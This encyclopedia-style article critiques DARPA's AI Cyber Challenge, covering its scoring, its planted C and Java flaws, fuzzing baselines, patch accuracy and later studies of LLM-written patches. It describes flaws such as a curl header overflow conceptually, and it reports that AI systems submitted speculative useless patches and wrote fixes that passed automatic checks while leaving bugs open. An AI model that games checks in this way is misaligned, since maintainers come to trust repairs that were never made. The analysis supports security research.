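# Criticisms and limitations of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)

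## What AIxCC tested, and what its organisers and critics say about it

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition for computer programs that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Banks, hospitals and utilities depend on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and the maintainers who run the projects are often unpaid. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined in March 2024 and, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, committed $20 million to prizes and to bringing the technology into use.

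Each team built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that searches source code for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) and writes patches to remove them. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, where the systems worked on modified copies of five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. DARPA (2024) announced that seven teams had won $2 million each and would go on to the final. The scored round of the final opened in late June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours, during which the teams could not access their own systems. In August, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, DARPA gave the first prize of $4 million to Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. The New York security firm Trail of Bits came second and the US and Korean firm Theori third.

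The most detailed study of the final is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. They put each team's budget at $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their LLM credit, so money did not constrain most of them. The teams used models from mid-2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the scores do not show what AI can do at the end of 2026.

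### One flaw, from crash to patch

Most of the flaws in the final were vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in copies of real software. One of them, described in DARPA's archive, was in a copy of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. When curl fetches a web page, the server's reply begins with headers, short lines that each hold a name and a value. The organisers added code that copies the value of one header, X-Powered-By, into a 64-byte block of memory (a buffer) without checking that it fits. If a server sends a 200-character value, curl writes past the end of the buffer, over whatever is next to it in memory. This error, called a buffer overflow, may crash the program, and in bad cases it lets an attacker take the program over.

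The standard automatic way to find such a flaw is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it crash. Fuzzing all of curl across a network would be slow and awkward, so developers write a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger one. Here the harness would pass the fuzzer's bytes to curl as if a server had sent them. A small overflow may do no visible damage, so developers fuzz a test version of the program with a built-in sanitizer, which stops the program when it detects a given kind of error, such as a write to memory that the program has not reserved. Google's free service OSS-Fuzz runs such tests continuously for open-source projects, and the final's challenges used its format.

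An LLM can read the new header code, identify the missing comparison and write an over-long header without making millions of guesses. Zhang and colleagues examined the teams' code and found that five of the seven finalists combined fuzzing with LLMs that generated crashing inputs directly.

To score for the discovery, the CRS had to submit a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that reproducibly crashes the program or trips a sanitizer when run through a harness. For the curl flaw, this input is a reply with a long enough X-Powered-By line. The contest had no other test for a vulnerability. Its rules, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), define one as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash".

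The patch should copy no more bytes than the buffer can hold and no more than the value contains. DARPA suggests two one-line fixes as valid, but neither is quite right. One always copies 64 bytes, so if the value is shorter, curl reads past its end, which is another memory error. The other takes the length from the text already in the buffer. The buffer is normally empty before the first copy, so curl copies nothing, which stops the crash but also breaks the feature. A patch is *semantically incorrect* if it passes the automatic checks but leaves the flaw partly open or changes what the program should do. The second fix would be semantically incorrect in this sense unless the checks included a test of the stored value, which it would fail.

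### What earned points

The final had two types of task. In a full scan, the CRS had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In a delta scan, it had 6 hours to search only for flaws that a given code change had introduced or exposed. The curl flaw came in a delta scan. All the scorable flaws were in C or Java. A system could earn points in four ways.

| Submission | What it had to achieve | Maximum points |
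|---|---|---|
| PoV | Crash the program reproducibly through a harness | 2 |
| Patch | Stop every known crashing input for a flaw and pass the functional tests | 6 |
| Assessment | Judge correctly whether a supplied bug report was true | 1 |
| Bundle | Link a PoV, a patch and a bug report that concern the same flaw | 7 |

The bundle was a bonus worth half the combined value of the PoV and the patch, plus up to 3 points for a correct link to a supplied bug report. The maximum was therefore 4 points without a report and 7 with one. Teams lost points for a wrong link. Zhang and colleagues say these weights all reflect how much developer time a submission saves or wastes, since a patch solves the problem, a PoV only shows that there is one, and a wrong link sends developers to look in the wrong place.

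Speed counted too. The organisers multiplied the value of each PoV and patch by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

which falls from 1 at the start of the task to 0.5 at the deadline. A perfect patch was thus worth 6 points at once, 4.5 halfway through and 3 at the last moment. Assessments lost value in the same way, from the moment the bug report arrived. An accuracy multiplier then cut a team's score on any challenge where too many of its submissions were wrong.

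### The results and their two denominators

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, counting any flaw that at least one system found or patched. DARPA's documents give different totals for the number planted. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that programme manager Andrew Carney showed on stage, gives 70, so the systems found 77% and patched 61%. The written announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), now gives 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%.

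An editor's note on that page attributes the change to a recount by the competition administrator "upon further review". ARPA-H repeats the correction, but neither it nor DARPA gives a reason for it. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the official competition database, also count 63. They mention five further challenges that the organisers did not score because they lacked harnesses, but they do not link these to the seven missing flaws, and any link would be a guess. The lower total is the better one to use because it is the official correction and matches the database. DARPA's own podcast still used the older total of 70 in late September 2025.

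DARPA's announcement also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities *identified*. The systems patched 43 of the 54 flaws they identified, or 80%; 68% is 43 out of all 63 planted flaws. The choice of denominator affects the comparison with the semifinal, where the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. The share of all planted flaws that were patched rose from 25% to 68%, while the share of found flaws that were patched rose from 68% to 80%, so most of the gain came from finding more flaws. The final also made it easier to score for a patch, because it dropped the semifinal's requirement that a system first prove the flaw itself.

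Two other figures are often quoted, 45 minutes and $152. The first is the average time to a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal, and it excludes flaws that nobody patched. The second is the cost per "task success" on Carney's slides, where a success can be a PoV, a patch, an assessment or a bundle, so it isn't the price of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and LLMs. At $152 each, that would pay for about 2,360 successes, so the count must include many successes on the same flaws. Dividing the same total by the 43 planted flaws patched gives roughly $8,300 each, but this overstates the cost of a repair because seven teams were duplicating one another's work.

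### Four views of the final

The organisers believe the final settled a question that was open in 2023. Carney told The Record (*DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition*, 2025) that AIxCC "has fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible" in finding and, above all, fixing vulnerabilities. In *AIxCC* (2025), DARPA's podcast episode on the results, Kathleen Fisher, who directs the DARPA office behind the contest, recalled that specialists had expected traditional program analysis to win but changed their minds as they built their systems. The organisers consider the evidence strong because the conditions were hard. The systems ran unattended over 54 million lines of code, on flaws that no person or LLM had seen before. They took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, and each success cost about $152. They also found 18 zero-days, real flaws that the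 organisers had not planted and the software's developers had not known about. Every finalist had to release its system as open source.

Zhang and colleagues agree that the advances are real. The systems solved 22 planted flaws that ordinary parallel fuzzing could not, and the paper credits this mainly to LLMs' ability to understand code. But they argue that the ranking mostly reflects how long the systems kept working and how accurate their submissions were. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits largely because its system kept working through all seven phases of the round, while Trail of Bits stopped gaining points after the third phase and Theori after the fourth. Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of the penalty for wrong submissions, which put it 8.7 points behind. They think the bottleneck is building systems robust enough to run alone for days.

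Zhang and colleagues have close ties to the competition. Taesoo Kim, the paper's last author, led Team Atlanta, and six of the other authors work for Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped DARPA run the competition. The finalist teams also reviewed the passages about themselves before submission. These ties gave the researchers access to the logs and the full database, which no independent group has matched. They do report failures by the winning team, including that Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every challenge built on one Java project. Their counts deserve more trust than their judgements of which team struck the best balance, a comparison that Team Atlanta wins.

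Critics doubt that the tasks resembled real security work. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, examined the flaws the organisers had planted in his project and judged them crude and easy enough for many current tools to find, though he admitted he had not looked much at the other projects. Trail of Bits, a competitor, had raised earlier concerns in *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024). It praised the use of real software but warned that LLMs might have memorised old flaws if the organisers reused them, and that teams could tune their systems to projects they knew in advance. High scorers, it argued, would then struggle outside the contest. DARPA had not yet written the rules for the final, and it later changed its approach on both points.

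The people who reported the real findings to the affected projects are concerned instead that a reproducible crash may not be a security bug. Helen Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that coordinated this disclosure. Before anyone fixes a reported bug, someone has to triage it, checking that it is real, new and a security matter. The last check depends on the project's threat model, its statement of which attacks it defends against. Woeste recounts in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced all 27 candidate issues from the contest, but some were outside the project's threat model. Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, tells its users to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts a program) when it processes a document, so an input that only causes an exception is not a vulnerability there. Woeste proposes that the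 systems read such statements and triage their own findings before reporting them.

Disagreement remains over whether success on planted flaws in C and Java predicts success on real ones, how many of the patches actually repaired the code, and whether the systems can work outside the contest without leaving maintainers to sort out the findings.

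## Whether planted flaws in C and Java were a fair test

The organisers of a contest like AIxCC can reintroduce old flaws that developers have already found and fixed. These flaws are realistic, but an LLM may have memorised them from its training data. Organisers can avoid this by writing new flaws, but these may not closely resemble the mistakes programmers make. Critics of AIxCC raised the first problem before the contest and the second after it.

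### Old flaws or new ones

DARPA's *Request for Comments Scoring and Exemplar Preview* (2023) invited the public to comment on draft scoring rules and a sample challenge. The sample put a buffer overflow from 2021 back into the Linux kernel, and Trail of Bits inferred that the other challenges would work the same way. It replied in January 2024 that published flaws are almost certainly in the training data of commercial LLMs, especially if a blog post has explained them. Trail of Bits asked DARPA to avoid any flaw that became public before the models' training ended, and to keep the projects behind at least 65% of the challenges secret so that teams could not tune their tools to them.

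On paper, DARPA's rules for the final went further. DARPA promised not to disclose any project before the round began. It also threatened to disqualify teams that trained a model as a lookup table of each project's flaws, or that compared the challenge code with the public original to see what the organisers had changed.

The teams already knew some of the projects. The organisers had used curl in the unscored exhibition rounds, which is why, according to AIxCC's *Dictionaries and leap seconds*, they ran no full scan of it in the final. Apache Tika, a Java library that extracts text from documents, had been in the semifinal. The teams could also prepare for OSS-Fuzz projects in general. Zhang and colleagues found that five of the seven teams brought test inputs they had collected beforehand, mostly from public sources. This doesn't seem a serious distortion, since anyone running such a system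 on a real OSS-Fuzz project can use the same inputs.

The organisers also dealt with most of the memorisation problem. They wrote most of the final's flaws by hand, as new flaws modelled on old ones, to keep training data from contaminating the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. At least one flaw, in the Java logging library Log4j, seems to be an exception. It sits in code from July 2013 and lets an attacker inject expressions that the library then evaluates. Both details match Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability that entered Log4j that month and became public in 2021. If the match is right, every model in the contest was probably trained on text about it, but it is only one of the 63 flaws.

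### The curl flaws, task by task

Writing new flaws exposed the organisers to the opposite complaint. In *AIxCC curl details*, Daniel Stenberg reviewed the five curl tasks and found the flaws straightforward and not deeply hidden. Three were null pointer errors, in which the program tries to use memory address zero and crashes. Each was in a handler for a network protocol that doesn't exist. Someone later told Stenberg that the general idea had been to reinsert flaws from old CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), but he did not know why the organisers hadn't done so for curl. They probably wanted to avoid flaws that AI models might have memorised.

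Stenberg used the task numbers on the contest's website, while Zhang and colleagues use their own labels. Matching the two takes some inference, but the organisers' notes make it fairly safe. The misspelt protocol name "totallyfineprotocl", which Stenberg quotes from task 9, also appears in AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V2*. The 64-byte header buffer identifies task 10, and the leap-second error identifies task 20. Task 24 can then be matched by elimination, because only one challenge with a null pointer error remains. Stenberg calls the header flaw a heap overflow, but the organisers and Zhang and colleagues class it as a stack overflow, which would put the buffer in a different region of memory.

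| Stenberg's task | Planted flaws, with the labels of Zhang and colleagues | Teams that scored with a PoV | Teams that scored with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Null pointer error after four fixed server replies (cu2-06) | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | Overflow of the X-Powered-By buffer (cu4-03); null pointer error after an encryption step (cu4-08) | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | Format string bug (cu5-01); leap-second error (cu5-02) | 5 | 4 |
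| 24 | Null pointer error after a series of byte manipulations (cu3-07) | 0 | 1 |
| 44 | None | 0 | 0 |

The counts are for whole tasks, so they don't show which of two flaws a team solved. The figures for task 20 may also include some of the three zero-days that the systems found there.

Task 24 shows that Stenberg's review missed how hard a flaw could be to reach. The faulty line is as crude as he says, but a system had to reach it to score. According to AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3*, the attacker's server first sends curl some bytes. Curl then changes them in several steps, for example by flipping certain bits in every byte, or by adding a fixed number and shifting the result. After each step the server must send back exactly what curl has computed. A real server could do this easily because it could calculate each answer as it went. A system in the contest had to put the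 whole conversation into one input, so it had to work out every answer in advance, which no team managed to do.

The second flaw in task 10 belongs to the same series. The organisers labelled its difficulty "maniac" in AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned*. The input must contain text that the system has encrypted with AES, a standard cipher, using a key in the source code, and then converted to base64, which writes binary data as plain characters. Again no team produced a working input. Zhang and colleagues blame LLM hallucination, saying the models kept getting the calculations wrong and needed a tool to check them.

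Stenberg's verdict is therefore right about spotting these flaws but not about proving them. A tool that only had to list suspicious lines would probably have flagged all three null pointer errors. One team scored with a patch for task 24 although nobody had made the program crash. Stenberg suspected that the real obstacle was the number of other issues the tools report, and he recalled that the company ZeroPath had recently sent curl more than 600 potential issues. Requiring an input that crashes the program removes most of these extra reports, but it also makes flaws with simple causes hard to score on.

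Only three of the seven teams scored with a PoV in task 10, although the organisers called its flaw, a header overflow, easy to trigger. Ordinary fuzzing missed the overflow in the experiment described below. Zhang and colleagues point out that the path to it runs through indirect calls, where the program chooses which function to call only as it runs.

Task 20 pairs an easy flaw with one the organisers meant to be hard. The easy one is in curl's code for DICT, an old protocol for looking up words in dictionaries. Curl passes a username to a function that interprets formatting codes, so a name containing such codes can make the program read or write memory it shouldn't. The hard one involves an array that holds text for the seconds 0 to 59. An added line switches curl to a time zone that includes leap seconds, and for the leap second at the end of 2016 the clock returns 60, which is past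 the end of the array. To trigger the error, a system had to account for this behaviour, write a complete exchange in the file-transfer protocol FTP and choose a timestamp that falls on a leap second.

The better objection to the curl flaws is that some are puzzles. The organisers based the null pointer series on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into programs deliberately made vulnerable. Ordinary programmers don't write a protocol that crashes after the right secret exchange. Zhang and colleagues describe the flaw in task 9, and two in other projects, as backdoors that are marked by the word "flag" and that a patch can simply delete. Such flaws test reasoning about code, but they are weak evidence of how well a system finds the mistakes developers make. The header overflow and the format string bug are closer to those mistakes.

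Task 44 puzzled Stenberg because it listed no vulnerabilities. AIxCC's *Towering Attitude* describes it as the real difference between curl 8.13.0 and 8.14.0, with no planted flaws. The only possible targets were zero-days, and no team scored. Zhang and colleagues count eight challenges without planted flaws, but they list twelve, a quarter of the 48 scored challenges.

### What ordinary fuzzing finds

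Curl accounts for only 6 of the 63 planted flaws. To measure how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer, without LLMs, on all 63. They gave it only the harnesses that could reach a flaw, with 16 processor cores for each. They ran it three times, for up to six hours each, and counted a flaw as found if any run hit it. The experiment used 8,906 hours of processor time.

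| | C | Java | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Ordinary fuzzing found | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Fuzzing missed, but at least one team found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The last row follows from the others by subtraction. Its two C flaws are the ones in curl that needed the byte manipulations and the encryption. So Stenberg was looking at the only C flaws in the final that neither the fuzzer nor any team found.

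Fuzzing found 75% of the C flaws but only 17% of the Java ones. The test conditions favored the fuzzer, because the contest systems were not told which harnesses mattered and had to divide their computing among as many as 55 in a single project. The result measures how hard the flaws were to find under good conditions and doesn't show how a plain fuzzer would have placed in the contest. Still, finding most of the C flaws did not require AI. The teams found 54 flaws, including all but two of the 34 that the fuzzer found.

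When a system missed a flaw that fuzzing could find, the cause was often mundane. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a system's disks. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d needed a sanitizer other than the usual one, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it.

The organisers wrote in their notes that they meant most of the easy flaws in Wireshark, the proxy program shadowsocks and the Linux system manager systemd to test patching and the recognition of duplicates. These three projects contain 21 of the 40 C flaws. The five in shadowsocks are one mistake repeated at different places in a long function, and some systems wrongly treated them as a single flaw. The organisers' explanation is a fair answer to the criticism that the contest was too easy, but it makes the headline count a weaker measure of discovery, because these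 projects contain a third of all the planted flaws.

The 22 flaws that only the teams found are better evidence for the new systems. Some required a valid PDF or spreadsheet, which random changes to an input rarely produce. Others could be reached only through a transformation of the input. In Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, an attacker could disguise a file path with URL encoding, which writes a character as a percent sign and a code. The library checked the path before decoding it, so the disguised path could lead outside the intended folder. An LLM can read the code and write such a path directly. One team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, added only LLM methods to plain parallel fuzzing and solved several flaws that the fuzzer had missed, which supports the view that the LLMs were responsible for the additional finds.

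But 15 of the 22 flaws came from delta scans, where the system could use the code change to narrow its search. That is half of the 30 flaws planted in delta scans, compared with 7 of the 33 in full scans. The changes were short, between 163 and 1,407 lines, so an LLM could concentrate on them, but the fuzzer did not use them. A fuzzer directed at the changed code, like those in two of the finalists' systems, would have been a stricter comparison.

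In the final's delta scans, the changes without a planted flaw were all much longer than those with one, ranging from 3,200 lines to over a million. A system that assumed every short change contained a flaw would have been right every time. Developers routinely review short, harmless changes, but the final included none, so the results don't show how the systems would behave in everyday use.

### From nine languages to two

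The original plan allowed many more languages. According to a January 2024 summary by Trail of Bits, at least half of the challenges were to be C or C++ programs with memory errors, and the rest could be in Java, Rust, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, Ruby or PHP. The draft scoring would have given a bonus to systems that handled many languages and types of flaw.

lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, recounts in *Two-year Recap* how the organisers cut this down after rounds of feedback. The semifinal covered C, Java and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is itself written mostly in C. Only lkmidas's team found a flaw in the kernel. The final dropped it, and DARPA counted only flaws in C and Java even where a project also contained other languages.

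DARPA's rules give no reason for the limit, but there were good practical ones. Google, which helped design the contest, tested its own system on the sample challenges. C, C++ and Java programs worked directly with the OSS-Fuzz tools. For the kernel, Google's engineers had to build a special version, run it in a virtual machine and write extra code to connect it to a fuzzer. Even after hours of running, the fuzzer struggled to find the sample flaw unless the engineers gave it inputs close to the answer. Zhang and colleagues say that each new project in the semifinal took the teams a lot of engineering, so the organisers adopted OSS-Fuzz for the final. A common format let seven systems work through 48 scored challenges without help, which would have been hard with nine languages, each with its own tools.

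Because the final used only C and Java, it provides no evidence on the languages of most web applications, such as JavaScript, Python and PHP. The C and Java results are also a poor guide to other languages because they differed so much from each other. Fuzzing did more than four times as well on the C flaws as on the Java ones, partly because Java inputs had to satisfy more complicated rules and the starting inputs were poorer.

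### Code without a harness, flaws without a crash

Within C and Java, a system could score only on code that a harness reached. The scored projects had about 300 harnesses in total. The organisers added projects to OSS-Fuzz where necessary, and they added a setting to curl's harness so that an input could trigger the leap-second flaw. Most software has not been prepared in this way, and someone has to write a harness before a system of this kind can prove that a flaw exists.

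DARPA knew this was a gap. It allowed for challenges without harnesses but classed them as unscored research, which was optional and had no budget of its own. The five such challenges in the final included the encryption library OpenSSL and the core of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. The organisers have also released SHERPA, a tool listed in AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* that generates harnesses for the parts of a program an attacker can reach. It may reduce the dependence in future, but the final's scores don't show how well it works. Zhang and colleagues leave automatic harness generation to later competitions.

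The other limit was that each flaw had to cause a crash, though this included cases where the Java sanitizers stop a program because an input makes it run an attacker's command or open a file it shouldn't. The planted flaws covered 34 types in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. But about half of the Java flaws only make the program run too long or use too much memory. Six of these shared one harness in PDFBox, a library for PDF files, and once the fuzzer hit one of them, repeated timeouts kept it from reaching others.

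Many serious flaws cause neither a crash nor a sanitizer report. A hospital program that lets one patient read another's records, for example, still runs normally. No general-purpose sanitizer can detect this flaw, because whether access is wrong depends on the hospital's rules about who may see which records.

AISLE, one of the companies whose AI tools for finding vulnerabilities Stenberg had praised, lists six flaws it found that curl's security team accepted as CVEs in 2026. Judging by their titles, only one is a memory error that a sanitizer would catch, so a system built only to win AIxCC would have had no reason to look for the other five. One of those five lets a connection bypass pinning, a check that the server has a key curl already knows. Curl then accepts a server it should refuse, but doesn't crash. All six are rated low severity, and the share of flaws that sanitizers miss is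 probably higher in curl than in most projects because curl has been fuzzed for years.

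## How many patches were wrong, and how errors were scored

Crashes were also the main test of a patch. The organisers applied each patch to the challenge code, rebuilt the program and ran every PoV that they or any team had for the flaw. A patch based on only one crashing input could therefore fail on another that a rival team had found.

The organisers also ran functional tests, which check that the program still works as intended. A patch that failed them scored no points but did not count as an error, probably because a system can rerun a crashing input to check its own patch but cannot identify every behaviour the organisers will test. Teams therefore risked little by submitting a patch that broke a feature. For example, of the two curl fixes that DARPA suggested, the one that never stores the header would at worst have scored no points.

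In the final, no part of the score measured a patch's effect on speed or memory use. Trail of Bits had objected to this in its comments on the draft rules, pointing out that a correct patch could slow a program so much that nobody would use it. It asked DARPA to make performance part of the functional score.

### The price of a wrong patch

For each challenge, the accuracy multiplier was

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

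where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate.

If a system submits a correct PoV, a correct patch and the correct link between them halfway through a task, it earns 1.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 9 points. The table shows what happens if the system also submits useless patches.

| Useless patches | r | AM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 8.96 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.938 | 8.44 |
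| 9 | 0.25 | 0.684 | 6.15 |

The first useless patch lowers the score by less than 0.04 points, while a correct patch for a second flaw in the same challenge would add 4.5. A guess therefore raises the expected score even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. After eight useless patches, a ninth guess still raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above about 7%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers chose this curve to leave room for experiment while still punishing systems that were mostly wrong. A harsher rule might have led teams to submit only the easiest patches, which would have been a poor result for a research contest. But a maintainer has to read a wrong patch before rejecting it. If a system submitted nine useless patches and one that worked, the maintainer would review ten patches to find the working one, and the system would keep 68% of its points.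 That fits poorly with the organisers' principle that points should reflect the developer time a submission saves or wastes, and it makes the scores a weak guide to how useful a system would be to a maintainer.

### Accuracy by team

Zhang and colleagues report how many patches counted towards each team's accuracy and what share of them were accurate. The third column is calculated from those two figures. The points lost include deductions for wrong submissions of every kind.

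| Team | Patches counted | Accurate patches | Patch accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | 0.6 |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 1.1 |

Across all seven teams, 99 of 202 patches were accurate, or 49%. Theori and Fuzzing Brain account for 89 of the 103 inaccurate ones.

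The penalty erased Theori's lead of about 7 points over Trail of Bits. Theori lost second place, and its prize fell from $3 million to $1.5 million. Soon after the final, Trail of Bits (2025) suspected that accuracy had won it second place, and the data support this. The company also reported an accuracy above 90%, which matches its PoVs (90.3%) but not its patches.

These percentages reflect more than failed repairs, because an extra patch for a flaw the team had already fixed could also count as inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues trace the low rates of Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. They think the systems probably generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

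Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse sometimes submitted patches without a proof of vulnerability (PoV), for suspected flaws they had not managed to trigger. They also did not work out the smallest set of patches that would stop all the crashes they knew of. The other four teams did, and they never submitted a patch without a PoV. Those four had a combined accuracy of 84%, against 28% for the other three. Since the two groups differed in both practices, the data can't show which one mattered more.

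A team could have perfect accuracy and still leave most of the flaws unrepaired. Shellphish, a university team, got its perfect record partly by being cautious. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting. It earned 54.3 points for patches, compared with Team Atlanta's 171.0, although faults such as a wrongly configured LLM budget also limited its score.

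Wrong patches also caused most of the errors in bundles, which linked related items. The teams submitted 99 bundles, of which 91 were correct. Seven of the other eight were wrong because the patch had failed, and one joined items that did not belong together.

### False alarms in bug reports

The contest also tested whether the systems could recognise a false alarm. The organisers sent out 13 bug reports in the format that code scanners use. Eight described real flaws and five did not, so a system that accepted every report would have been right eight times. 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish relied mainly on an LLM to judge the reports, and got 10 and 9 right respectively.

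Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accepted a report only if it matched a PoV and otherwise gave no answer. This is a safe way to score, but it never identifies a report as false, so it is of little help to a maintainer, since someone still has to check the false reports. Even with this rule, Team Atlanta accepted two of the five false reports because it wrongly matched them to crashes it had found. Thirteen reports are too few to rank the systems.

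### Patches that passed every automatic check

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the 63 planted flaws were to repair by giving two simple agents the crashing input and sanitizer report for each one. One agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool. The other was MultiRetrieval, a small part of Team Atlanta's system that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Each agent had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches per run. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks.

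| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
| Rejected by the experts | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Accepted | 33 | 31 |

The figures seem to count flaws rather than individual patches, since Zhang and colleagues also give 33 and 31 as the numbers of flaws patchable by each agent. With automatic checks alone, Claude Code would have appeared to repair 84% of the flaws and MultiRetrieval 90%. After the review, the shares were 52% for Claude Code and 49% for MultiRetrieval. The LLM calls cost $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, and the review took a person-week for each agent.

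Some of the rejected patches stopped the symptom without fixing the bug. In PDFBox, for example, a malformed document could cause an infinite loop, and the agents often capped the number of iterations. The test input then no longer hung the program, but the bug remained, and a large valid document might now hit the cap.

Other patches fixed only part of the flaw. An XML file can refer to another file or a web address, and an unsafely configured parser will fetch it. An attacker can use this to read private files or make a server contact an address the attacker chooses. Developers prevent this by changing several parser settings, but the patch for one such flaw in PDFBox left out a critical one.

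A third group of patches changed what the program does. The archives that Commons Compress unpacks may contain symbolic links, small files that point to another path, and a malicious link can lead outside the destination folder. The patch should have checked where a link led without changing it. Instead, it turned relative links, such as "the folder next to this one", into full paths, so the links would break if the user moved the unpacked folder. The functional tests did not cover this. In two other projects, the agents' patches introduced new bugs, including a memory leak.

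*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) gives the general reason automatic checks miss such errors. Rerunning known inputs and tests shows only that those cases now pass, and the same flaw may still be reachable by another path.

Members of Team Atlanta report that the organisers inspected patches by hand as well as checking them automatically. With automatic checks alone, many of the 43 planted flaws counted as patched might still have been open. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the team's patching system, says the inspection took place after the round, so a patch had to be semantically correct to score. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that the team submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and that 31 earned points after this inspection. Zhang and colleagues don't mention the inspection when they set out the scoring rules.

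The inspection would also explain why only 37 of the 48 patches that Team Atlanta says it submitted entered its official accuracy rate. The difference of 11 matches the number of plausible patches that earned no points. Although some may have been duplicates, the organisers seem to have withheld points for these patches without counting them as errors. If so, only 31 of the team's 48 patches, or 65%, earned points, compared with its official accuracy of 83.8%.

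Zhang and colleagues treat the inaccurate patches of Team Atlanta (16%) and Trail of Bits (21%) as semantically incorrect, and compare these rates with the 38% and 46% of the two simple agents. The comparison is uneven because the agents' rates cover only patches that passed every automatic check, while the teams' rates also include patches that did not. A closer match for Team Atlanta is 26%, the share of its plausible patches that earned no points (11 of 42). By that measure, Team Atlanta's winning system still did better than the simple agents, but by less than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

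The contest systems repaired 16 flaws that neither simple agent could. The agents repaired 9 that no contest system did, probably because those systems had never found a crashing input or had run out of time. Seven Java flaws went unrepaired by any system or agent. Four of these were infinite loops, for which a crash report reveals little about where the mistake is.

### Patches by newer models

The harshest results for newer models come from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026), a study from the security company 1Password. The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws that had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, including one in the Linux kernel known as Copy Fail. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they chose recent flaws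 so that the models would not have memorised the fixes. They also chose flaws whose official fixes involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

Each model wrote 540 patches per flaw, under three sets of working conditions and with nine different prompts. Some prompts deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. The researchers excluded 400 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the outcome:

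| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompts contained only correct guidance and was 15% when the guidance was wrong. Many of the successful patches were also fragile. In Spring AI, a Java library, text from a user could reach a component that runs it as code. The right repair replaces that component with a restricted one, but the models often filtered certain characters out of the text instead, so an attacker might still exploit the flaw with different characters.

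A serious weakness of the study is that the two models graded the patches, including their own. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports from the paper that the automatic grades agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. The post also describes a mistake in the answer key. The graders received only the kernel maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail, which contained a small error that the maintainers corrected in their next change. The graders caught just 24 of the 248 patches that repeated this error. For the flaw in Chrome, they accepted many patches that had only moved the problem elsewhere.

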